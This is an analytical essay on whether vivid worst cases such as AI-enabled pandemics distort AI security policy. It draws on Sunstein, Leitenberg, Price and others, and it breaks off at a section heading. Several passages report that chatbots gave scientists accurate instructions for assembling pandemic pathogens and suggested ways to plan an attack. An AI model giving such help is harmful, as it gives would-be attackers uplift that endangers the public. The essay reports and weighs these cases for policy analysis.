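# Probability Neglect and AI Policy: Do Vivid Worst Cases Distort Priorities?

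## What probability neglect is and how it entered the AI debate

Probability neglect is the tendency to react to how bad an outcome would be while paying little attention to how likely it is. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term in *Probability Neglect* (2002), an essay published the year after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters. Psychologists test for the tendency in experiments, and lawyers use it to explain why governments sometimes spend heavily on remote dangers and sometimes ignore serious ones. In the debate about artificial intelligence (AI), it bears on catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes or enables harm on a very large scale, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Some security analysts think frightening scenarios, above all an engineered pandemic, have drawn officials' attention away from more likely threats. Others think officials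 more often treat catastrophic AI risk as if it were zero.

### The 2023 briefing and the fear of a pathogen

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small sealed box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, beside the West Wing, to brief officials on pandemics that AI might make possible. The box held twelve test tubes of ingredients that could start a deadly pandemic if someone put them together correctly. According to *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (Hersman and Nelson, 2026), an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe and then offered ideas for planning an attack.

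Accounts of who did what differ a little. According to an earlier report, Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the chatbot also gave the recipe to Casagrande. In *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Gabriel Dance writes that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), questioned ChatGPT, put the unassembled pieces into test tubes and packed the box, and that a colleague took it to the White House meeting. Dance gives more detail about the preparation, and the accounts fit together if that colleague was Casagrande.

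The box is evidence only that a widely used chatbot gave accurate instructions to a scientist who already knew the subject well enough to recognise them as accurate. It cannot show how many people would want to follow such instructions, or how many of those could do the laboratory work. But the test tubes turn an abstract danger into something officials can see, and Hersman and Nelson judge that the prop "sent a powerful message" to the people in the room.

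In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that its writers had privately asked almost every AI leader which AI risk worried them most. Almost all named a killer pathogen that spreads too silently, widely and quickly for anyone to stop. The column then describes step by step how such an attack might unfold, which makes it a good example of a vivid worst case, a concrete and gripping account of the worst plausible outcome. It gives much less space to likelihood, calling the attack plausible but adding that "This isn't a likely scenario".

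They do cite some numbers, from a survey of 272 experts in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. According to Axios, the experts saw a 12% chance that AI's dangerous capabilities lead to a catastrophe by 2030 even with efforts to reduce the risk, and more than 20% without them. But the survey counted as catastrophic anything that causes more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage, so a sufficiently expensive cyberattack would qualify. A reader who has just pictured the pathogen that the AI leaders fear could easily mistake the 12% for the probability of that pathogen.

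### Sunstein's definition

Sunstein argues that when people feel strong emotions, they focus on the outcome and give too little thought to how likely it is. He thinks large differences in probability often still change their behaviour, but by far less than the standard theory of rational choice predicts.

Sunstein imagines someone who will pay $100 to remove a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $900. The expected loss, meaning the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, is 90 cents, so $100 is a very high price. It need not involve probability neglect, though, because people who dislike risk will pay more than the expected loss, and economists allow for that. The problem arises if the same person would also pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing the $900. The expected loss is then only 0.9 cents, a hundredth of what it was, and under the standard theory the payment should be smaller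 too.

Dislike of risk does not explain this pattern, and a little algebra shows why. Let *w* be a person's wealth and *u* a function that measures how much each level of wealth is worth to them. Paying a modest sum *x* costs them about *x* · *u*′(*w*). Living with a small probability *p* of losing *L* costs them *p* · [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − *L*)]. The most they should pay is the sum that makes these two equal:

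*x* ≈ *p* · [*u*(*w*) − *u*(*w* − *L*)] / *u*′(*w*)

The term in brackets is larger for someone who dreads the loss, so that person pays more at any given probability. But the term does not contain *p*, so when *p* falls a hundredfold, even a very cautious person should pay about a hundredth as much.

Sunstein applied probability neglect to complacency as well as panic. He wrote that agencies that overlook probability can end up in "either indifference to real risks or costly expenditures for little or no gain". Both errors can arise because people tend to sort situations into "safe" and "unsafe" instead of asking how likely the harm is. They ignore a danger they class as safe, then give it a great deal of attention once they class it as unsafe, although its probability may hardly have changed. Sunstein adds that people are unrealistically optimistic and dislike the anxiety of admitting a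 risk, which helps to keep many dangers in the "safe" category.

This sorting can be sensible for one person. Nobody has time to weigh every 1-in-500,000 chance of death, and rounding it down to zero does little harm. A government that does the same makes a serious mistake, because about 400 people will die if 200 million each face that chance. Sunstein therefore holds officials to a stricter standard than citizens, and expects them neither to ignore small risks nor to exaggerate them.

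His advice on communication also makes the 2023 briefing harder to judge. If a government wants people to attend to a real danger they are ignoring, he recommends showing them the worst case instead of statistics. Casagrande's container might therefore have corrected neglect of a real danger or caused probability neglect, depending on how likely the danger was.

### Neighbouring ideas

Analysts often confuse probability neglect with the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely because examples of it come easily to mind. Someone who lived through COVID-19 and concludes that another pandemic must be close is using availability to estimate a probability, perhaps wrongly. Probability neglect is accepting that the odds are one in 10,000 but wanting the same response as if they were one in ten. Sunstein concedes that the two are hard to tell apart in real cases, but he suggests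 that availability is the less likely explanation when officials have published the odds and people ignore them.

Availability can also make people too calm, because no example comes to mind of a disaster that has never happened. Peter Bergen, writing in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), quotes the strategist Thomas Schelling on planners' tendency "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Bergen describes senior officials under George W. Bush erring in both directions. Before September 11 they discounted al-Qa'ida despite a stream of CIA warnings, and afterwards they became so preoccupied with terrorists using weapons of mass destruction that they went to war in Iraq. His account does not establish whether they misjudged the odds or stopped considering them. Critics of current AI policy face the same difficulty when they infer a state of mind from a decision.

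Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk, describes something closer to neglect. Kahneman and Tversky found that people give small probabilities too much weight when the stakes are high, which explains why the same person may buy both insurance and lottery tickets. Someone who treats a 1-in-1,000 chance as though it were 1 in 100 will overpay for protection but will still pay less if the chance drops far enough, whereas someone who neglects probability will hardly change what they pay. The distinction is not sharp, because under prospect theory people also respond too weakly to differences among small probabilities, and Sunstein grants that one might read the theory as describing a form of neglect. Emotion is central to Sunstein's account but has no special role in the original version of prospect theory.

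Deliberate caution about very large harms can look like probability neglect even when it takes probability into account. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) writes in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a possible AI failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. This follows from expected loss, since a harm a thousand times larger deserves the same attention at a thousandth of the probability. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from an AI that could threaten the whole species.

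Someone who follows Price does consider probability but sets a very low threshold for it. However, a great many scenarios would meet that threshold, and it doesn't determine how much to spend on each. Sunstein makes a similar allowance. He thinks it is generally foolish to spend heavily on dangers that will almost certainly never arrive, but he adds in a footnote that the money might be well spent on protection against large-scale catastrophes, such as biological terrorism.

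### The insensitivity test

Fear, caution and neglect can all make an official anxious, so the level of concern is a poor guide to which is the cause. A better test is to hold the outcome fixed, change the stated probability, and see whether concern or willingness to pay changes with it. The experiments with electric shocks and arsenic that Sunstein relies on have this form. So does the $900 example, where the $100 payment becomes suspect only if it stays the same when the odds change.

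A minister who spends a great deal on defence against engineered pathogens may have multiplied a small probability by a million deaths and found the programme cheap. Another who spends nothing may have read the same estimates and judged the probability too low to justify a programme. Each minister's reaction to a new probability estimate would be better evidence of neglect than the level of concern alone.

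Such estimates exist, and most depend on uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person beyond what they could do with other tools, such as an internet search. In one model, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* considers AI that enables more science graduates to make dangerous pathogens and also helps them plan attacks. It concludes that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding 12,000 expected deaths a year. A minister who accepted those figures should become much more concerned about lone attackers, because the chance would have risen nearly sevenfold, and would fail the test if their concern stayed at its old level, high or low.

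People may ignore a change in probability for reasons other than strong emotion. Sunstein points out that many people have no feel for the difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and treat both as "low, but not zero". Others may not believe the number they have been given. Probability neglect is also harder to detect outside the laboratory, because nobody can change the odds and keep everything else the same. A new estimate usually reaches officials along with news coverage, lobbying and an election calendar, so a change in their spending (or the lack of one) is weaker evidence than a change in a volunteer's bid.

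The test also requires a probability that can be varied. Decision-makers know or can estimate the probabilities under risk, but not under uncertainty. One rule for decisions under uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. Sunstein accepts that concentrating on the worst case can be reasonable under uncertainty, and Lawfare has published an argument for applying maximin to AI regulation on those grounds. An official who plans for the worst because nobody can estimate the odds is therefore not showing probability neglect, but one who does so despite having a good estimate may well be.

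Much of the AI dispute is about which of these situations officials are in, and the answer may differ from one danger to the next. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that forecasts of human extinction are no basis for decisions. Estimates of the risk of biological attacks can draw on some history, though not much.

### The two positions

April Arnold and Al Mauroni, two specialists in unconventional weapons, make the critics' case in *Possible Is Not Plausible* (2026). They argue that hypothetical AI-enabled bioweapons dominate the headlines while Russia uses the chemical agent chloropicrin in Ukraine and the Chinese military rethinks biological warfare. Neither uses Sunstein's term "probability neglect" there, but Mauroni raises the same issue in an earlier essay, *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, when he asks "what are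 the risk probabilities?" He also asks how much money such a remote risk should get compared with a natural pandemic, which is much more likely. Price, on the other side, argues that people who dismiss catastrophic AI risk have rarely asked how sure they would need to be to do so safely, and that the burden of proof falls mainly on them.

Some people who worry about the influence of vivid scenarios still take AI risks seriously. Hersman and Nelson treat Casagrande's test tubes as a sign that AI has lowered the barriers to engineering a pandemic, but also argue that AI companies have focused too narrowly on a lone attacker with a virus. They want "more probable" threats, including chemical weapons, improvised explosives and attacks by states, to get more attention too.

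## The case that vivid worst cases distort AI policy

The critics mainly worry that focusing on one threat takes attention or money away from another. They differ over which threat loses out. Arnold and Mauroni point mainly to the weapons of hostile states, Hersman and Nelson also include organised terrorist groups and home-made explosives, and Mauroni, writing alone, points to the next natural pandemic. None of them claims that AI could never help someone make a biological weapon.

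### The threats that may lose out

Arnold and Mauroni write as specialists in weapons of mass destruction who think outsiders have taken over their subject. In their account, advisers who knew the weapons guided policy during the Cold War, but after September 11 people from neighbouring fields dominated the discussion with untested scenarios. American policymakers lost interest when the invasion of Iraq turned up no such weapons, although Russia, Syria, North Korea and Iran went on developing or using them. Arnold and Mauroni describe a repeating cycle in which an attack surprises Washington, the military improvises, and a commission asks why nobody was ready. They fear that excitement about AI will start the cycle again.

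They blame four things. First, officials express alarm about these weapons in strategy documents, but the Pentagon's spending on chemical and biological defence has stayed roughly flat for 20 years. Second, offices stretch their missions to suit political aims without extra money or attention from Congress. Third, newcomers have joined the debate as AI, synthetic biology and drones have become central to defence, and some of them suggest that anyone with a chatbot could become a bioterrorist. Fourth, the vocabulary has become so loose that "weapon of mass destruction" can now mean fentanyl, and calling a natural outbreak a "biothreat" can justify spending defence money on it.

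Only the complaint about newcomers concerns AI directly. Arnold and Mauroni concede that the newcomers' fears "may be valid", but they don't want a hypothetical threat to replace existing ones until someone produces a threat assessment, or a decision framework, that goes beyond proof of concept. Otherwise, they argue, the same funds will have to cover a longer list of possible weapons, and troops' existing defences will weaken.

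Arnold and Mauroni do not expect the government to reopen the offices it has closed, so their remedies are modest. They want specialists in medicine, intelligence and chemical and biological defence to talk to one another more often, and they want policymakers to rely more on data about real incidents. The University of Maryland collects such data on violent non-state groups, and they suggest that AI companies help pay for the work now that federal funding has ended. They would also like companies to put biological weapons experts on their advisory councils, and the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency to teach officials how to question worst-case scenarios.

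Someone who thinks AI-assisted bioweapons are a serious danger could support all of this. The experts whose loss Arnold and Mauroni regret also took the AI threat seriously. Nover writes in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat* that one of the offices since closed had sent President Biden a report on how to limit the threat.

Hersman and Nelson, who take the AI threat seriously, explain why safety work built around a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves gaps. A company that tests whether its model could help this person learns little about whether it could help someone make sarin, because making a chemical weapon involves different steps. Some companies publish their pandemic tests without saying whether the same models could help with chemical or explosive attacks. Hersman and Nelson also think a narrow focus could make a pandemic more likely, since a person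 who asks a chatbot about explosives may be rehearsing for a biological attack, and a company that watches only for the worst case would miss the warning.

They propose a partnership in which staff with security clearances combine governments' secret intelligence about attackers with the companies' knowledge of their models and of suspicious users. Mauroni thinks their article is worth reading but doubts such partnerships will ever happen.

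There is some historical support for taking chemical weapons seriously. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo was willing to use both chemical and biological weapons but succeeded only with chemical ones. It released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It had also spent four years trying to produce biological agents and failed, according to Milton Leitenberg's *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), published by the US Army War College.

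But a threat can be "more probable" and still deserve less attention. Suppose a chemical attack would kill 100 people and an engineered pandemic a million. The pandemic then has the larger expected loss unless the chemical attack is more than 10,000 times as likely. Hersman and Nelson give no probabilities, so readers cannot tell whether it is. Their argument is stronger as a claim about which test a company should run next. A company that has already run many pandemic tests might learn much more from its first serious test for explosives than from another pandemic test. It could accept this without thinking pandemics any less dangerous.

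### The lone attacker and the gun

Mauroni asks why a disturbed person who wanted to kill would bother with biology when he could buy a rifle at a gun show and shoot people at a shopping mall. He says states have little use for a novel AI-designed germ either, because older biological agents would serve them well, and using an unengineered one might make it easier to avoid blame. He makes an exception for people like Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist the FBI held responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, who already had the training an ordinary attacker lacks.

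Mauroni takes from Leitenberg a list of five things an attacker has to get right, from obtaining a suitable strain to dispersing it. He grants that an AI model without safeguards could help with the steps in between, but he considers the first and last steps big obstacles and says that articles on AI-assisted bioterrorism usually leave them out. The attacker would also have to avoid telling anyone, or the police might hear of the plan.

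His argument is easier to assess as a product of three numbers:

expected successful attacks per year = *N* · *c* · *s*

Here *N* is the number of people who set out to kill on a large scale in a given year, *c* is the share of them who choose a biological weapon, and *s* is the chance that such an attempt succeeds. Mauroni thinks *c* is tiny because these people can use guns instead, and *s* is tiny because pathogens are hard to get and disperse.

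AI could raise *s*, and doubling *s* would double the expected number of attacks, however small it was before. AI might also raise *c*. Killers prefer guns partly because biological attacks are hard, so some might switch if AI made them easier. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaida both tried to get biological agents although they had other ways of killing, which suggests that *c* is not zero among groups that want mass casualties. Mauroni challenges readers to name an existing terrorist group with such ambitions, and these examples from the 1990s and early 2000s don't really meet that challenge.

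On the other hand, twice a very small number is still very small. The answer to Mauroni's question about how much to spend depends on the size of the product, and he asks for the probabilities without offering any. Uplift trials, which compare people working with and without AI, can help estimate part of *s* but not *N*.

### How a fear could become a policy

The critics mostly describe the result, a policy debate captured by gripping scenarios. Work in law and economics suggests that this could happen when a story arouses enough emotion to make people ignore the odds. Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser observe that campaigners and politicians often describe tragedies but rarely quote probabilities. Their paper *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (2009) compares two imagined campaigns against drunk driving. One tells drivers that they have a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash,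 and the other shows a car wrapped around a tree and a grieving family. Sunstein and Zeckhauser predict that the picture would work better.

People then repeat the story to one another. Timur Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, call the result an availability cascade, a self-reinforcing process in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. People who know little about a subject adopt the belief that others seem to hold (an informational cascade), and people who want approval or fear criticism repeat the belief or keep quiet about their doubts (a reputational cascade). Neither response is irrational. Someone with no time to study toxic waste does reasonably well by listening to people who seem to have studied it, but those people may have been listening to each other.

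Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. Newspapers began to report residents' fears in the late 1970s. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, went from door to door, organised protests and took coffins to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Kuran and Sunstein call people like her "availability entrepreneurs" because they work to make a danger prominent. Someone leaked a study of chromosome damage to the press before other scientists had reviewed it, and people who questioned the alarming findings risked being accused of helping a cover-up.

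President Carter declared an emergency, and in 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law, which provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up waste sites. In 1982 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that it had found no evidence of contamination in 6,000 samples from the area and elsewhere. By then Americans had come to regard waste dumps as one of the country's worst environmental problems, and they still did when Kuran and Sunstein were writing. Publicity was only part of the cause, because the agency had been drafting a law before the story broke.

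The last step is the official response. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) use the term action bias for people's preference for acting even where the usual reasons to act do not apply. In their surveys about hypothetical environmental decisions, respondents who could help one of two sites preferred improving one to stopping the other from getting worse, although the framing made the difference arbitrary. Zeckhauser and Sunstein expect more action bias where officials can win credit for responding or will be blamed for doing nothing. George W. Bush's administration, for example, was blamed when it suspended a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water, and it then gave way to the public outcry.

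The survey result does not fit pandemics well, because an official who prevents one has no improvement to show. If credit matters as much as Zeckhauser and Sunstein think, officials may prefer visible gestures, such as a task force or a new law, to measures that work without being noticed. The desire for credit could also lead them to do too little if nobody is watching.

Parts of the AI debate look like a cascade. Bloomberg Law, Hersman and Nelson, and Dance have all told the story of Casagrande's test tubes. Hiebert tells it too, in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism*, but names the chatbot as Anthropic's Claude instead of ChatGPT. Anyone who reads all four accounts may feel that evidence is accumulating, even though they all describe the same box of test tubes.

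The fear also spread before there was much evidence for it. In November 2023, Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* described the two companies as taking the danger seriously, but its reporter judged there was not yet enough evidence that chatbots increase it.

Other parts fit badly. Axios put its question to AI leaders in private, where there is less pressure to conform, and almost all of them still named a pathogen. That counts somewhat against a reputational cascade, but an informational one would produce the same agreement if the leaders had been reading and talking to one another. Public demand, which was strong at Love Canal, is harder to find. News From The States quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complaining that he keeps flashing "the warning lights" and that the world is not taking the company seriously.

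AI companies do not always act as availability entrepreneurs. When scientists told the press that chatbots had given them alarming answers about biological weapons, both Anthropic and OpenAI played down the results, according to Futurism. An Anthropic manager said there was an "enormous difference" between plausible text and what someone would need to act.

Evidence of a cascade would not show that the underlying claim is false. Kuran and Sunstein say such campaigns often do good by forcing people to discuss problems they have ignored for years, and they count the struggle for black civil rights as a cascade.

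### Disagreement or bias?

Zeckhauser and Sunstein list four possible causes of overreaction to risk. People may be indignant about a risk that others impose on them. They may misjudge the probability. Analysts may combine so many cautious assumptions that their estimate is far too high. Or people may have a good estimate and ignore it because the outcome frightens them. Only the last of these is probability neglect. In the other cases, people have made a different mistake or may have different values.

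Most of Leitenberg's evidence concerns bad estimates. He complains that between 1995 and 2000 analysts counted hoaxes as biological incidents, exaggerated the likely casualties and greatly overstated how easily terrorists could make biological agents. He also faults Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise in which former officials and others acted out the response to a smallpox attack. Its designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others, although the historical average was three. In the third round of infection, one original case leads to 1,000 new cases at the higher rate and 27 at the lower, so players facing the higher rate can do very little to stop the outbreak.

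Leitenberg sometimes overstates his own case. He criticises a model of an attack on the American milk supply, saying its results could be wrong by a factor of a billion because three of its inputs were each uncertain by a factor of about a thousand. That figure is itself a worst case, because it requires all three inputs to be wrong by the full amount in the same direction.

Other parts of his evidence come closer to neglect. In 1999 congressional auditors reported that nobody in the government had prepared a proper assessment of the chemical and biological terrorist threat, and the foreword to his study says that Washington committed almost $30 billion within four years with virtually no threat analysis. Officials who spend without an estimate cannot adjust their spending to the odds, though they may still have had a rough judgement of the threat, and the anthrax letters gave them a reason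 to raise it.

Leitenberg also criticises the exercises for not addressing how likely the attack was. The criticism is only partly fair, because a fire drill also assumes a fire. It is stronger when organisers present an exercise as evidence that attacks are likely. After Atlantic Storm, a 2005 smallpox exercise, one of its main creators, Tara O'Toole, said "The age of Bioterror is now." By then her group had lowered its assumed infection rate from ten to three, apparently without becoming less alarmed. This resembles failing a test for insensitivity to probability, but such a test would vary the probability of an attack, whereas the group had changed its assumption about how fast the disease spreads.

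Two European advisers had suggested that Atlantic Storm should be about pandemic flu, but the organisers refused. A flu pandemic would have been at least as deadly as the simulated attack and, in Leitenberg's view, much more likely. The National Institutes of Health were then planning to spend less than a tenth as much on influenza as on biodefence. COVID-19 has since made his preference look wise, although the organisers might answer that they meant to prepare for an attack.

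He also compares bioterrorism with malaria, tuberculosis and HIV/AIDS, which together killed about five million people a year when he was writing. A biological attack that killed 100 million people would need a yearly probability of 5% to cause the same expected number of deaths. His comparison therefore uses probability, at least implicitly, and it puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who calls bioterrorism the greatest threat in the world.

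A year later, Leitenberg (2006) wrote in *Bioterrorism, hyped* that people were exaggerating the risk "systematically and deliberately". If so, they understood the odds well enough to misstate them, and if anyone was neglecting probability, it was their audience.

The critics of AI policy have less evidence than Leitenberg had. Neither Arnold and Mauroni nor Mauroni alone identifies a time when estimates of the risk of an AI-assisted attack fell and officials stayed just as worried. They infer bias because a threat they consider remote gets so much attention, but someone who thought the threat was larger would see that attention as sensible. Officials also can't ignore reliable probabilities if there are none, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the essay on unreliable forecasts, believe there are none for human extinction.

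Writers also disagree about which threats draw attention and money away from others. Hiebert thinks that rivalry between great powers is distracting governments from terrorists, roughly the reverse of what Arnold and Mauroni say. Mauroni quotes Junaid Nabi, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, who argues that money for natural pandemics crowds out defence against engineered ones. These writers cannot all be right about the same budget, and settling the matter would require evidence that a particular programme lost money or staff because another gained them.

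Zeckhauser and Sunstein admit that it is hard to call precautions excessive in any single case. In 2001, for example, there may have been a larger anthrax conspiracy that was never carried out. They think a pattern of excess becomes clear across dozens of cases. That is a reasonable way to argue, but a fair set of cases would have to include the warnings that officials regretted ignoring.

### What past attacks can reveal about a new capability

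Leitenberg and Mauroni are both reassured that terrorists have rarely tried to use biological weapons and have mostly failed when they did. But people who failed without a new tool may succeed with it, and we can't tell from past attacks what that tool makes possible.

Gerald Epstein made a version of this reply to Congress in 2005. He accepted that terrorist groups' present abilities matter for judging how likely an attack is soon. But defences take years to build, and he expected advances in biotechnology to "inevitably" bring weapons within terrorists' reach in the meantime. Leitenberg answered that "inevitably" is a longer time than several years. D. A. Henderson, an epidemiologist, had complained in 1998 that people dismissed bioterrorism because it had so seldom happened. Leitenberg replied that he knew of nobody who argued this, and that the only serious question was how difficult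 the science was.

If an attack of some kind has the same probability *p* every year, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Fifty quiet years would be less than 5% likely if *p* were above about 6%, so a record that long suggests the annual risk is no higher than that. Four quiet years, roughly the time since the release of ChatGPT, would be less than 5% likely only if *p* were above about 53%, so they rule out very little. The longer record is more informative only if *p* has stayed the same, and people who worry about AI think it has risen.

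Leitenberg reports that Aum Shinrikyo never obtained virulent strains and apparently could not work successfully with the strains it had. A chatbot might have helped with the second problem, but it is much less clear that it could have solved the first. The cult's failure is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was before chatbots existed, but it is still some evidence.

Anyone can make the reply about new capabilities at any time, and it has a poor record. In January 2005 Bill Frist, the Republican leader in the Senate, predicted that a biological attack by terrorists was inevitable within ten years, but the catastrophe he had in mind did not happen in that time. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told senators that AI might enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. He was forecasting what people would be able to do, so the absence of an attack neither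 refutes nor supports his forecast.

The best evidence on such a forecast comes from tests of what people can do with AI. Futurism reports that a 2025 RAND study found that models released in 2024 could "meaningfully contribute" to the development of biological weapons, the kind of claim that trials with volunteers can check. Arnold and Mauroni are wary of scenarios supported by neither real incidents nor a threat assessment. Insisting on real incidents would mean waiting for an attack before preparing for one, but a good threat assessment could draw on such trials.

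## The case that officials neglect catastrophic AI risk

Some writers think it is a mistake to wait for an incident, because the worst AI disasters might leave nobody able to learn from the first one. They argue that officials have to judge the danger in advance, and they believe that officials and commentators usually dismiss it too quickly.

### Price's rule

Price thinks people in hazardous trades, such as aviation and zoo-keeping, already follow his rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone ignores it. He suggests that people forget this in public debate because it has no slogan. A journalist who confuses correlation with causation can expect to be told that "correlation is not causation", and Price offers "big bang, low bar" as a similar reminder about risk.

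His main example is a 2023 editorial in *Nature*. The editors urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. They described talk of existential risk as fearmongering and suggested that it helps technology firms by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. A week later, the *Washington Post* called the danger "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who thought the warnings sounded more like religion than research.

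Price objects that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be as certain about AI as they sounded, when leading scientists such as Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, were worried. He doesn't say the editors were wrong, and he accepts that there are major figures on both sides, but he does not think the two sides need equally strong evidence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, in which emergency doctors examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one is so dangerous, whereas criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. Wrongly ignoring an extinction risk would be far worse than either error, so Price wants very strong evidence from anyone who proposes to ignore it.

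Price's limit of one in 10 million, which he takes from commercial aviation, is demanding. Suppose an official thinks there is only a 1% chance that the worried scientists are right, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if they are. The official must then put the probability of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 or more, which is at least a thousand times Price's limit. With the second figure still at 1%, the official would have to be more than 99.999% sure that the scientists are wrong to get below the limit.

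The same calculation would make almost any disaster worth attention if a few qualified people feared it. Both 1% figures are also guesses. Price's advice to listen to experts shortens the list of disasters only if we know who the experts are. Someone who can build an AI system may be no better than anyone else at estimating the chance that its successors will destroy humanity.

He also draws on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. The company first recommended delaying the launch. After a NASA official said he was "appalled" by the advice, Thiokol's managers overruled their engineers. All seven crew members died. NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of 1 in 100,000 per launch, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was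 about 1 in 100.

If the engineers were right, the managers were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The managers had a bad estimate and disliked the people who offered a better one, but they were not ignoring a probability they accepted. Price admits the comparison with AI is imperfect, because Thiokol's engineers had designed the part they were worried about, while nobody has yet built the AI systems that some scientists fear most.

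Price also rejects the choice between present and future harms, arguing that any sensible regulator will have to deal with both. But he grants that time and money are limited, so his argument does not fully answer the critics' worry that attention to future harms will displace attention to present ones.

### Why people might dismiss a catastrophe

In 2012, after Hurricane Sandy, Sunstein asked in *Worst-Case Scenarios*, published in The New Republic, why some people ignore official warnings. He again blamed people's dislike of thinking about disasters and their optimism, noting that most drivers believe they are less likely than the average driver to have a serious accident. He added that people who remember warnings that came to nothing, as some New Orleans residents did before Hurricane Katrina, may conclude that there is nothing to fear. Complacency also spreads when members of a group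 assure one another that nothing can go badly wrong, much as alarm spreads in an availability cascade.

Memory may matter most for AI, because nobody remembers an AI catastrophe. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that societies handle very rare disasters badly because people have no memory of them. The title refers to the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies can learn from experience to prevent that, but they cannot learn in the same way from a disaster that has never happened.

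Wiener gives three reasons for the neglect of catastrophic risks. People discount what they cannot recall (the "unavailability heuristic"), their feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims ("mass numbing"), and the threat of punishment or a lawsuit means little if nobody would be left to bring the case ("underdeterrence"). He expects experts to worry more than the public about such disasters, the reverse of the usual pattern for dangers that people have experienced. He also thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for early precaution than uncertainty is. But he warns that careless precautions can misplace priorities or create new catastrophic risks, a concern close to Arnold and Mauroni's.

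Catastrophic AI risk may be easier to neglect than a pandemic or a nuclear war, because people can picture those and both have precedents, whereas a takeover by machines can sound like the plot of a film. Russell once asked an audience to imagine that a superior alien civilisation had sent notice that it would arrive in 30 to 50 years. He expected the news to cause pandemonium, and he called the response to superintelligent AI underwhelming, although he considers its arrival much more likely than that of aliens.

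Russell's alien comparison is weaker than it looks, because a message from the aliens would remove most of the doubt about whether they were coming. People would be panicking about something nearly certain, whereas many who are unconcerned about superintelligent AI doubt that anyone will build it soon. The comparison is a stronger criticism of people who expect it within a few decades and still pay no attention.

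Peter Sandman, who advises companies and public agencies on how to talk about risk, tries to explain in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016) why the same kind of risk can produce either panic or indifference. He thinks people find it hard to keep in mind that something is both terrible and unlikely, so they focus on one fact and play down the other. Which one they focus on depends mainly on "outrage", his word for how much a risk angers or frightens them.

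Sandman compares a hazard that kills 50 scattered people a year with another that has a 1-in-10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. The expected loss is 50 deaths a year in both cases, but people tolerate the scattered deaths and not the threat to the neighbourhood. We might therefore expect people to worry too much about extinction. Sandman agrees that overreaction to rare disasters is more common than underreaction, and says most clients who consult him about such disasters want the public to calm down.

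Sandman thinks extinction is different for several reasons. Some people find the prospect unbearable and deny it. Others see nothing they can do about it, or do not consider it their responsibility. People also tend to round a very small chance down to zero, a habit psychologists have studied in experiments. Finally, people who want the benefits of a technology are inclined to think it is safe, and Sandman names AI as an example. An official counting on AI for economic growth or military strength would have the same motive.

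Sandman's account is hard to disprove because it explains panic by high outrage, and inaction by either too little outrage or so much that people go into denial. He relies mostly on his long experience as a consultant, and his theory can't predict how officials will respond to a new warning without a separate measure of outrage.

The people who build AI may have biases too. *Cognitive Biases Contributing to AI X-risk*, an excerpt cut from a 2018 draft on AI safety research, points to the illusion of control, people's tendency to expect more personal success than the odds justify, and cites a review of 53 experiments on it. It also mentions people's insensitivity to differences of scale, but concedes that this could make them overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it.

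Most of these explanations describe people who estimate the odds badly, usually because they want the danger to be small. Sandman comes closest to describing probability neglect when he says that people often fail to estimate risks that don't upset them at all.

### Asking for more evidence first

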